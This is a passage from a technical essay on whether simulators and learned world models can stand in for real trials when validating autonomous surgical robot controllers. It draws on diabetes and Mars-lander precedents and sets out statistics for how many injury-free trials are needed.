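The points lie exactly on a line, so the correlation is 1. The simulator ranks the controllers correctly, so the MMRV is 0. But every simulated success rate is too high, by 25 percentage points on average. A team using the simulator to choose a controller would correctly choose D, but if they also used it to decide whether D was safe, they would expect one failure in ten runs when the real rate is one in five.

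If the simulator had swapped C and D, the bias would stay the same but the MMRV would be 0.10, because C and D would each have a violation of 20 points and the other two would have none. Errors can also cancel out in the bias, so a simulator that overrates one controller by 30 points and underrates another by 30 has an average bias of zero.

### Two world models for surgery

Zbinden and colleagues saved controllers from three families halfway through training and at the end, which gave six checkpoints. Each checkpoint attempted four suturing tasks on a practice pad: picking up a needle, passing it from one gripper to the other, pushing it through the pad, and tying a knot. They ran ten real trials per checkpoint and task, 240 in all, and three simulated runs from the first image of each real trial.

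Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.72 when people scored the videos and 0.76 when the classifier did. The bias was +14 points with human scoring and +15 with the classifier. The correlation was highest for knot tying, at 0.84, and lowest for passing the needle, at 0.47. Each task's correlation rests on only six checkpoints, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

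Most of the simulator's errors were false successes. In one typical error, the gripper closes in slightly the wrong place and the needle snaps into it anyway. Less often, the needle drops out of a perfect grasp. Zbinden and colleagues blame training data that covered too few situations. If nearly every closing gripper in the recordings ends up holding a needle, the network is likely to predict a held needle after a near miss too.

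They tested this by training a second version of the world model without the recordings of failed attempts. Its upward bias more than doubled, to +33 points. Its ranking was only slightly worse, with the MMRV going from 0.13 to 0.15, although the average correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.62. The invented example is therefore plausible, since a team looking only at the ranking would barely have noticed the increase in bias.

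The study also includes a small test on gallbladder removal. It used a version of SRT-H, the controller that clipped and cut ducts in pig specimens. This version received only the endoscope's view because the simulator generates a single view. Across nine specimens, the controller made three attempts each at placing the first clip, placing the third clip, and cutting the cystic duct. It succeeded in 7 of 9 real attempts and 8 of 9 simulated ones. The raters' reasons for the simulated failure included the scissors missing the duct and cutting the wrong tube, so a world model can at least produce the second error, which matters most in this operation.

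Seven successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%, so the near match doesn't establish much. The training data are a bigger worry because the gallbladder recordings contain successes and recoveries but no failures, like the data for the suturing model that overstated success by 33 points. A world model trained on them has few examples of bad cuts to learn from.

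Gamazo Tejero and colleagues rebuilt the suturing simulator to run in real time so that a surgeon could steer it. They trained a faster network to imitate a slower one, which cut the number of steps needed to turn random noise into an image from 35 to as few as two. They trained on the same suturing recordings, including the failures, and tested six checkpoints from the same three families on the same four tasks.

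The pooled correlation was 0.70, close to the original's. By task, it was 0.67 for picking up the needle, 0.77 for pushing it through the pad, −0.39 for passing it between grippers and −0.24 for tying a knot. For the last two, controllers that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot, though with six points neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The pooled correlation is presumably higher because it also reflects differences between tasks. If one task is easier than another both in reality and in simulation, the pooled correlation can be high even when the simulator ranks the controllers wrongly within each task. Anyone choosing a controller for one task therefore needs the correlation for that task.

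The bias was −12 points, so this simulator was too pessimistic. The sign changed even though the two simulators share their suturing data and much of their design, so a correction worked out for one version of a simulator may have the wrong sign for the next. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues attribute the poor results on the two harder tasks mainly to overlapping thin structures, which their slower network handled much better. They conclude that the fast version can't yet replace the original for fine two-handed work.

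### Comparisons on other robots

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) is close to a real-life version of the invented example. Hickok built a digital twin, a physics simulation matched to one particular real setup, for a cheap 3D-printed robot arm that moves household objects around a table. Five controllers attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the arm. Their ranking was the same in both, giving an MMRV of 0, though with so few trials the true value could be as high as 0.17. All five did worse on the arm. The best controller's success rate fell from 84% in simulation to 64% on the arm, and the others fell from 67% to 53%, 56% to 24%, 49% to 18%, and 24% to 16%.

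The average bias is 21 points, but subtracting it doesn't correct the individual estimates. The third controller's estimate would be 35%, compared with its actual 24%, and the last controller's would be 3%, compared with 16%. Part of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place. Errors like this affect some controllers more than others, depending on how roughly they move.

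Hickok suggests treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success. That held for all five of these controllers, but it isn't a general rule, because the suturing simulator and the one in the rabbit study both underestimated real success. Even a valid upper limit can only help someone reject a controller, since approving one requires a lower limit on its success.

All five of Hickok's controllers had learned to act, or at least to grasp, in the same simulator used to test them. Controllers trained this way can do better in simulation than in reality, and *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can get. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to take over a retractor, the instrument that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The full controller grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated trials and in 90% of real trials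 on an artificial abdomen.

They also trained seven altered versions, each missing one component. One received the whole camera image, without the mask that normally hides everything except the retractor. It grasped the retractor in 88% of simulated trials, the third-best result of the eight versions, but in only 22% of trials on the real robot, the worst result. Without the mask, the controller had learned to act against simulated backgrounds, so testing it against more of them couldn't reveal the problem. Across all eight versions, success rates ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% on the real robot, with a correlation of only about 0.3. The two best versions in simulation were also the two best in reality, so the team could have chosen a good controller from the simulated results, but not learned from them how badly the unmasked version would perform.

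The controller has to grasp the retractor and keep the wound open when the surgeon lets go. The full controller kept it open in 78% of real trials. The simulator contained no deformable tissue, so it could measure how far the retractor had shifted but not whether the wound had stayed open. One altered version of the controller grasped the retractor in 78% of real trials but kept the wound open in only 34%.

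Fitting the simulator to the actual objects helps considerably. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) scanned a robot's workspace with a phone and rebuilt it by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as small, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. They modelled each object the robot would handle as a web of springs. To set the springs' stiffness, they filmed a person handling the object and adjusted the model until it moved in the same way. The controllers had trained only on real recordings, so they had no advantage from earlier practice in the simulator.

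| Simulator | Packing a soft toy | Threading a rope through a clip | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconstruction | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without matching colours to the robot's cameras | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Without the detailed fitting of the physics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Standard simulator | not possible | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success. Colour mattered more than physics for the rigid block and the rope, while physics mattered more for the toy. The standard simulator couldn't handle the toy and treated the rope as a chain of links. Each checkpoint had only 16 to 27 trials, and nothing in these tasks tears, bleeds or gets cut. A surgical team could perhaps fit a spring model to a duct by pulling on it gently, but that wouldn't show how the duct behaves after it is cut.

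Results vary widely in newer comparisons, all of them outside surgery. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three physics simulators with 1,115 real runs of five controllers and found average correlations of 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. For the simulator with the lowest average, the correlation was 0.70 when the testers changed the appearance of the scene and 0.09 when they reworded the instructions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between world-model and real results on four tasks, including threading rope, with slightly higher scores in simulation.

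The best result is from *RoboWorld* (2026), a world model whose scores for eight general-purpose controllers correlated at 0.99 with their standing in a large real-world comparison. Those scores are averages over many tasks and places, and the agreement improved as the variety grew, probably because errors on single tasks cancel out. A hospital approving a controller for one step of one operation wouldn't benefit from this averaging.

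### Whether simulated failures resemble real ones

A simulator could reproduce every controller's success rate but not the reasons controllers fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models for this problem, mostly using a physics simulator in place of reality. The world model that best matched the success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with them, but only 0.05 with how often each controller failed at each stage of a task. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because a second run of the physics simulator correlated with the first at 0.94 and 0.90 on the same two measures. In one block-sorting task, 66% of a controller's reference runs failed while grasping the small block. In one world model, that figure was 6% and most of the failures happened later, while placing a block, so a team relying on it would have tried to fix the wrong part of the controller.

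They also looked for pairs of nearly identical starting scenes where a controller succeeded much more often from one than from the other. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. Across 60 such pairs, the world models understated the change in 95% of comparisons. This is a serious weakness for testing tasks that nobody can restart, because a tester who shifts the grasp by two millimetres in one of these world models will tend to see too little change in the success rate.

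Digital twins may do better here. Hickok trained one controller on real recordings and another on simulated ones, then compared how they failed. On familiar objects, 69% of the real failures and 62% of the simulated ones were placement errors. On unfamiliar kinds of object, both controllers mostly failed by choosing the wrong object or failing to grip it. But when both controllers failed on the same arrangement of objects, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time.

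Training a world model on the results of altered movements can reduce false successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of successful runs and altered the movements partway through, for example by opening the gripper too early. They then executed the altered movements and trained a world model on the results. On a physical arm picking up a cup, a model trained only on successes had predicted an outcome closer to success than to failure for 90% of the movements that failed. After the new training, the figure was 33%.

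In a matched comparison in simulation, a model trained on these altered runs distinguished success from failure much better than one trained on the same number of ordinary failures, probably because each altered run shows how a small change in movement changes the outcome. Surgical teams could do this on specimens, including deliberately cutting the wrong duct and recording the result.

A less optimistic model can still be inaccurate. On one group of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' model predicted failure for nearly every run, so it rarely mistook a failure for a success but rated 99% of the successful runs as failures. A small average bias can also mislead. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a bias of only +0.4 points for a world model that had also trained on altered movements, but the model's individual success rates were off by 7 points on average. The study compared the model with another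 simulator and fixed the controllers' movements in advance, so no controller had to react to the generated images.

### What simulated runs can support

Simulated runs are good enough for choosing candidates if the team has checked the simulator's ranking on the task in question. A wrong choice at this stage wastes some time on the real robot, and physical trials will usually reveal it. Taking the best few candidates forward is safer than taking only the winner, because the simulator often can't separate controllers with similar scores. Controllers trained in the simulator used to test them need particular caution.

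Simulated runs can also find faults, but a failure is more informative than a success. If the simulated scissors cut the wrong tube, the team can set up the same starting state on a specimen and soon learn whether the fault is real. A thousand successful runs may mean that the controller is sound or that the simulator cannot produce the failure. For example, if simulated tissue sticks to the jaws, no number of runs will reveal a weak grip. The team can test for this problem by checking that movements known to fail on the real robot also fail in the simulator.

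An absolute success rate needs much more support. The team must have run the controller, or close relatives of it, both in simulation and in reality on the same task and equipment, and found that the differences in results are small and similar across controllers. The simulated starting states must reflect the patients or sites that the controller will encounter. Statistical methods can use a modest number of real runs to correct a simulator's bias, and regulators have their own requirements for accepting a simulator's results, but both depend on real runs for comparison.

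How accurate the simulator must be depends on the claim. An error of a few percentage points may be tolerable for an assistant that pulls thread. But the surgical world models are biased by 12 to 15 percentage points in one direction or the other, about 20 times the higher estimates of how often surgeons injure the bile duct, so none of these simulators could show that a controller injures fewer patients than a surgeon does. A team could measure the bias for the cut itself on specimens, using one duct per trial, but the bias on living, bleeding tissue would remain unknown.

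## When a simulator can replace a real trial

A simulator with a known error can still replace some real trials, and a regulator has accepted one on those terms.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

For medical devices, the usual method comes from V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its own framework heavily on the standard, as Mezher reported in *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022) when the draft framework came out. The FDA published the final version as *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) and had listed no revision by April 2026.

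The method starts with the decision. A team writes down the question it has to answer, such as whether a controller will cut the cystic duct and leave the common bile duct alone. It then states what the simulator will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. The risk of relying on the simulator combines the weight of its results in the decision with the harm that a wrong decision would do. The higher that risk, the stronger the evidence the team needs that the simulator is right. Three possible uses of a simulated gallbladder removal show how much the demands can differ:

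| Use of the simulator | Weight in the decision | Harm if it is wrong | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which controllers to try on specimens | Moderate, since real trials follow | Wasted specimens | It ranked earlier controllers correctly |
| Skipping animal trials before supervised operations on people | High | An injury, unless the surgeon stops the robot in time | Its predictions matched real results, including the ways controllers failed |
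| Approving unsupervised cuts | Nearly total | A divided bile duct | Its error for the cut itself is well below the acceptable injury rate |

The evidence comes from three kinds of check. Verification tests whether the program solves its own equations correctly. For example, one could verify the organ model from the rabbit study by rebuilding it from smaller tetrahedra and running it with shorter time steps. If the simulated appendix then ended up somewhere else, its earlier position would have been a numerical artefact.

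Validation must compare the simulator's predictions with real measurements of the quantity that matters for the decision, under conditions close to those of the intended use. A simulator that accurately predicts how far the bowel moves when a grasper lifts it may still be wrong about where a blade will cut it.

Uncertainty analysis estimates how much a result could change because some inputs aren't known exactly. The rabbit group, for instance, could repeat its simulated runs with tissue ranging from the softest plausible to the stiffest. If a controller succeeded across that range, the exact stiffness would hardly matter. If it failed on stiff tissue, someone would have to measure the stiffness.

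World models fit this scheme badly because they contain no equations of tissue mechanics to verify and no stiffness setting to vary. The FDA's guidance covers physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models, which excludes a network that learned tissue behaviour from video. A manufacturer could still follow the same steps, but would have to persuade the regulator without an agreed framework for this kind of model.

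### A simulator that replaced animal trials

The most favourable precedent comes from type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death, so developers used to test the program on animals before trying it on people.

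In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, known as UVA/Padova, as a substitute for those animal trials. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its equations model how glucose and insulin move through the stomach, gut, liver, blood and other tissues. Each patient has their own values for 26 parameters, the most important of which determine how strongly the patient responds to insulin. The simulator also reproduces the errors of three commercial sensors and the delay before insulin pumped under the skin reaches the blood.

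The virtual patients were based partly on assumptions rather than on measurements of real patients. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), reliable data on how the parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The team kept the spread found in those adults and shifted the averages, for instance by assuming that people with diabetes produce more glucose and that children are more sensitive to insulin. It then drew the 300 patients at random from the adjusted distributions.

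Kovatchev and colleagues checked the result against real data. The virtual patients reproduced the range of insulin responses seen in children and adults, glucose traces from a clinical trial in children, and episodes of moderately low glucose that researchers had induced in adults. For one of the sensors, the simulated errors closely matched those of 56 real devices on 28 patients. For example, 0.6% of simulated readings and 0.5% of real ones were more than 30 mg/dl too low.

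The simulator could also run experiments that nobody would try on a person. In one, the pump jammed at its maximum rate and emptied its 300-unit reservoir. A virtual patient highly sensitive to insulin went from normal to low glucose in 37.5 minutes, while one with low sensitivity took more than two hours. A designer could use such figures to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

In April 2008, the FDA relied solely on simulated tests, in place of animal tests, when it allowed a human trial of an artificial pancreas. Kovatchev and colleagues write that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in people, and they call simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute. The artificial pancreas still had to be tested in adults with diabetes, and *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (2010)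 summarises that trial, which ran in several countries in 2008 and 2009.

Experience with real patients then revealed a serious flaw in the 2008 simulator, which underestimated low blood glucose. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system in type 1* gives this as the reason for a new version in 2013, in which insulin has a stronger effect once glucose falls below a certain level. Dalla Man and colleagues checked this on 32 people with diabetes whose glucose researchers had lowered under controlled conditions. They also added glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose, and a rule for discarding virtual patients with implausible physiology.

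Until 2018, a virtual patient in the UVA/Padova simulator responded to the same meal identically at breakfast and at dinner. Kovatchev and colleagues had pointed out this omission in 2009, when there were too few measurements to fix it. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) fixed it by extending the model to a full day.

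So the simulator that the FDA accepted gave overly optimistic results for the most dangerous error an artificial pancreas can make. Accepting it was still reasonable because the next step was a supervised trial, where staff can give glucose to a patient whose level drops too far. A surgeon supervising a robot has no comparable remedy if it cuts the wrong duct.

### A simulator that missed the cause of a crash

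The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on 19 October 2016, during a descent it could attempt only once. Nobody can rehearse a full Mars landing on Earth because the gravity and atmosphere are different. According to the official inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a single end-to-end simulator was the only tool for checking beforehand that the lander could complete its descent. The team ran it many times under randomly varied conditions (Monte Carlo simulation) and used the results to set the design margins. NASA uses the same approach.

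The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the rest took about two minutes:

1. The lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a warning flag.
2. While the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of which way the lander was pointing ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.
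3. To get the height, the software multiplied the distance measured by the radar by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become a height of −3.9 km.
4. With a height below ground level, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and shut them off. The lander was still 3.7 km up, and it hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

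The simulator's parachute model left out area oscillations, in which an open canopy repeatedly shrinks and swells in supersonic flow. The inquiry found that these oscillations alone could explain the violent swinging. After the crash, NASA engineers ran a more detailed model of their own, and many of the runs exceeded the sensor's limit. Wind-tunnel tests and earlier NASA flights also supported this explanation. More runs of ESA's simulator would not have revealed the problem, because the effect was missing from every run.

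Some simulated landings before the flight had, however, shown rotation faster than 150 degrees per second. Nobody followed this up with a worst-case analysis, which deliberately sets the uncertain inputs to their most unfavourable combination.

The inquiry found four root causes. One was the parachute model, and the others were failures of engineering and management. The team believed that the sensor's warning flag lasted 15 milliseconds. It lasted much longer, and nobody tested its duration after the supplier delivered the sensor. A false rotation reading of 150 degrees per second adds up to only about 2 degrees over 15 milliseconds. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that with a flag that short, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other root causes would have stayed hidden. The successful landing would then have seemed to confirm the simulator, even though its parachute model was wrong.

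More physical testing would have helped only if it had reproduced the conditions of the real task. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but the inquiry found that this test would have missed the problem too, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound. Similarly, a test on an organ without circulation cannot reveal bleeding.

### Why one precedent went better

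| | Insulin dosing | Landing on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must track | Mainly glucose and insulin in a few parts of the body | A rigid lander and a flexible canopy in turbulent flow |
| How well people know the equations | Approximate, but fitted to experiments | Well for the lander, poorly for the canopy |
| Data on variation between cases | Measurements from many people | Wind-tunnel tests and a few earlier landings |
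| Real outcomes for checking predictions | Glucose readings from trial after trial | None for the whole descent until the landing itself |

The diabetes equations were not very accurate at first, but they were simple enough for researchers to find the errors. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a later version with 13 differential equations. Researchers can check its most important output with a blood test. When patients' glucose fell lower than predicted, the team could trace the error to how the model represented insulin's action at low glucose levels and correct it. Schiaparelli's designers had no such feedback before the flight, so their best protection would have been to assume the worst about the parts they understood least.

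### Suturing, cutting and cautery

Surgical tasks differ on the same points. Suturing on a practice pad comes closest to the diabetes case. A camera can see the needle, the grippers and most of the thread, and a team can tell within a minute whether the stitch has worked and repeat the task hundreds of times at little cost. The main obstacle is the thread, which both kinds of simulator handle poorly. If a team solved that problem, simulated runs could reasonably replace many bench trials. Suturing a patient is harder to model, because a stitch that looks sound may leak or tear out later.

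Cutting is even harder to simulate. A duct lies among membranes, fat and vessels, each with its own strength, and the camera shows only the surface. Zbinden and colleagues write that even advanced simulators with functions for cutting, suturing and cautery lack realistic models of tissue made of several materials. Inflammation or scarring can also make each material's properties vary between patients. Each test of the simulator against real tissue also uses up a duct.

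Cautery, which cuts or seals tissue with heat, is probably the worst candidate of the three for simulation. The heat spreads below the surface, where cameras can't detect it, and the tissue's properties change as it dries out. A burn to the bile duct may cause symptoms only days or weeks after the operation, so a tester can't be sure of the real outcome when the trial ends.

Researchers have so far mostly measured whether simulated tissue looks right, as Gamazo Tejero and colleagues acknowledge. For their gallbladder simulator, Zbinden and colleagues replayed recorded instrument movements and compared the generated frames with the real video, using average pixel difference and a structural similarity score. Such averages can hide small but important errors. In a 288 by 512 pixel image, the size Gamazo Tejero and colleagues generate, a stretch of duct 100 pixels long and 10 wide fills less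 than 1% of the frame, so a simulator could put the duct in the wrong place and still score well. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues propose also testing whether the simulated scene responds correctly to the robot's movements.

The rabbit group compared marked points on real and simulated tissue, which is closer to what an assessor needs, but the typical error was larger than the width of many ducts, and the group tested lifting, not cutting. For a cut, a team would have to compare where the tissue parted, how far the neighbouring structures moved and whether the blades touched any of them.

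A team can make the problem easier by testing the choice of which tube to cut separately from the cut itself. Most bile duct injuries come from choosing the wrong tube, and a simulator can test that choice without modeling the cut if it has realistic anatomy and images, and tissue that moves believably as the instruments expose it. Surgeons and radiologists have documented how ducts vary, so a team could build several hundred virtual gallbladders that over-represent the unusual arrangements, much as the diabetes researchers built their virtual patients. The team would still need specimens and living tissue to test the cut.

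### When the simulator and the controller share their data

A world model can have the same blind spots as the controller it tests. Zbinden and colleagues trained their gallbladder simulator on the dataset that Kim and colleagues had collected for their controller. It contains 16,506 episodes, or about 18 hours, covering 17 steps of the operation. All of the data came from one robot, and none of the episodes ended in failure. In a situation missing from these recordings, the controller may choose a bad action and the simulator may wrongly predict that it will work.

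This objection, that the test is circular, gets stronger as the controller improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller fails in 10% of real operations, half of them in situations that the recordings cover and half in situations they don't. The simulator reproduces 90% of the failures in covered situations and 10% of the rest. It then shows a failure rate of

$$0.05\times 0.9+0.05\times 0.1=5\% .$$

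The team records more demonstrations of the same kind and retrains the controller, which reduces the failures in covered situations from 5% of operations to 1%. The real failure rate is now 6%, but the simulator shows

$$0.01\times 0.9+0.05\times 0.1=1.4\% .$$

The simulator understated the failure rate by a factor of two before the retraining and by a factor of more than four afterwards, because most of the remaining failures were ones it couldn't reproduce.

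A controller designed in a physics simulator can also end up tuned to the simulator's mistakes. This could have happened in the first multinational artificial pancreas study, because developers designed its controller entirely on 300 virtual patients. But the simulator's equations and parameters came from separate physiological studies, and the human trials that followed were an independent check.

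Developers of surgical world models can do something similar by using data that the controller never had. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues started from a model trained on about 22 million frames from 32 datasets, which covered nine kinds of robot and included recordings from living tissue. They then specialised it on suturing recordings and kept the failed attempts, which had made the earlier simulator less biased. Extra data only helps if it includes situations missing from the controller's own recordings, and a large collection of successful operations may contain no cut through the wrong duct either.

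Held-out real trials are a stronger check on the simulator. A team runs the controller on new specimens, preferably from another supplier and with another surgeon setting up the scene, and compares the results with the simulator's predictions. This measures the simulator's error even when nobody has thought of its cause. If the team then adjusts the simulator to fit those trials, it needs new trials to test the adjusted simulator.

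A small set of real trials can easily miss a rare failure. If a controller cut the wrong duct in one operation in 200, 30 held-out trials would have about a 14% chance of including such a cut. A simulator that could never produce that error would therefore probably still match the results of all 30 trials.

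## How many trials are enough

The number of trials a team needs depends on how rare an error it has to rule out, so the team has to set a target error rate first.

### The rate a controller has to match

For gallbladder removal, the obvious target is surgeons' rate of bile duct injury. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports injuries of any kind in 0.4% of planned keyhole operations and 0.8% of emergency ones, and major injuries in 0.1% and 0.3%.

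Published rates of bile duct injury vary a lot, partly because researchers define injury differently. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies and found 18,259 injuries in about 6.5 million operations, or 0.28%. One large British study in that pool counted only injuries that needed reconstruction and found 0.09%, while a Swedish study found 1.46%. A team therefore has to define an injury before it counts injuries.

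Validation also requires choosing which surgeons to compare the controller with. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) studied injuries that needed surgical repair among older Americans. The rate was 0.23% after ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.72% after robotic surgery. The robotic rate was about three times as high in low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk patients alike, so sicker patients probably don't explain the difference, but surgeons' inexperience with the robot might. The ordinary keyhole rate is the fairer target because most patients could have that operation instead, though a manufacturer could argue that its controller only has to match surgeons who use the same robot.

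### The rule of three

Take 0.4% as the target. If a controller injures the duct with probability $p$ in each operation, and the operations are independent, the chance of $n$ operations in a row without an injury is $(1-p)^n$. The team wants a test that a controller no better than the target would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-0.004)^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.996}\approx 748 .$$

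Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the number of trials needed is roughly $3/p$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after $n$ trials without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

| Target | Injury rate | Trials needed, with no injury |
|---|---|---|
| All injuries, emergency keyhole surgery | 0.8% | 373 |
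| Injuries needing repair, surgeon using a robot | 0.72% | 415 |
| All injuries, planned keyhole surgery | 0.4% | 748 |
| Injuries needing repair, keyhole surgery | 0.23% | 1,301 |
| Major injuries, planned keyhole surgery | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A stricter target would be the rate at which surgical robots already harm patients through faults and accidents. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, counted about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 robotic procedures in the US between 2007 and 2013, and many events probably went unreported. Showing that a controller stays below that rate would take about 3,600 trials.

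"95% confidence" means only that a controller worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the controller is good enough.

Good controllers can easily fail this test too. A controller with half the surgeons' injury rate has a 22% chance of completing 748 trials without an injury, and one with a tenth of their rate has a 74% chance. A team can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test, with 1,185 trials if it accepts one injury or about 1,570 if it accepts two. It has to choose the limit beforehand, because extending the test after an injury would make a bad controller more likely to pass.

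### Eight in eight and three in four

The surgical results published so far are much smaller. *SRT-H* reports success on all eight pig gallbladders. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a Clopper–Pearson interval, which leaves out any success rate that would make the observed result, or a more extreme one, less than 2.5% likely. For eight successes in eight trials, the lowest success rate $s$ in the interval satisfies

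$$s^8=0.025,\qquad s\approx 0.63 .$$

Eight successes in eight trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 37%. A controller that failed in one operation out of twelve would have an even chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

For the rabbit operations, the whole system succeeded in three of four if the fourth counts as a failure, which gives an interval from 19% to 99%. Yee and colleagues report that a component guarding the robot's joint limits stopped the arm at the start of that operation, before the learned controller had done anything, and that the surgeon finished by hand. Leaving that operation out, to measure only how well the learned controller operates once it has control, gives three successes in three and an interval from 29% to 100%. If only harm to the animal counts as a failure, there were no failures in four operations, because all four rabbits survived the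 following week without visible problems, but the harm rate could still be as high as 60%.

Each of these counts is reasonable, but a team should choose one before seeing the results by writing down what starts and ends a trial.

### Independent trials and a fixed controller

The formula $(1-p)^n$ assumes that each trial tells the team something new. *SRT-H*'s controller places six clips per gallbladder, so eight operations contain 48 clip placements. If these were independent, 48 successes would limit the failure rate per clip to about 7%. But six clips on one gallbladder share the same anatomy, lighting and camera position. If the outcomes of two clips on the same gallbladder have a correlation $\rho$, then $n$ clips in groups of $m$ are worth roughly

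$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, the 48 clips are worth about 14. With $\rho=1$ they are worth 8, one for each gallbladder.

Whole operations can depend on each other too. All four rabbit operations took place on the same day, so anything specific to that day, such as the calibration of the arms, affected all of them.

The trials must also be a fair sample of the conditions in which the controller will be used. *SurgVIL* (2026) tested one controller on a needle task and recorded 19 successes in 20 trials on a suture pad, then none in 20 on pig liver and gallbladder. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate has a lower limit of 75% on the pad and an upper limit of 17% on tissue. Both intervals can be correct, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance variation under one set of conditions. A thousand more trials on the pad would have narrowed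 the first interval without making it a better estimate of the success rate on tissue.

Finally, a count of injury-free trials applies to only one version of the controller. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test evidence for a reliability claim come from the same version of the software, so a team that fixes a failure needs new evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one, and that a team can rule this out only by running the new version for a long time without trouble. Retraining a neural network can also change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure. A team that retrains after trial 700 can use what it has learned to build a better controller, but it must restart its count of injury-free trials from zero.

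### Failure rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with aircraft, where a typical requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, should put the chance of another $t$ hours without failure at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

This gives even odds that the program will run without failing for as long again as it already has. Even odds of a billion more hours therefore require a billion hours of testing. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A single test machine would need about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, and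 10,000 machines running at once would need 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid this problem. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system as its developers debugged it. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so later fixes remove rarer ones and improve the program less.

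Surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.4% of operations, which is far more often than one in a billion. If an operation lasts about an hour, that rate falls in the range that Butler and Finelli call low reliability, which testing can in principle establish. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as a case where humans make enough errors that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The obstacle in surgery is the expense and potential harm of each trial. A well-funded team could buy 750 pig gallbladders, but using 750 live animals would be hard to justify, and 750 patients would bear the risk while the team was still finding out how large it was.

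### Using what the team already knows

Before the first trial, a team already has evidence from simulated runs, design reviews and perhaps a separate safety component that it has checked thoroughly. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. The assessor expresses their initial beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it after the trials. But when the trials contain few failures or none, the updated distribution depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which an assessor can seldom justify.

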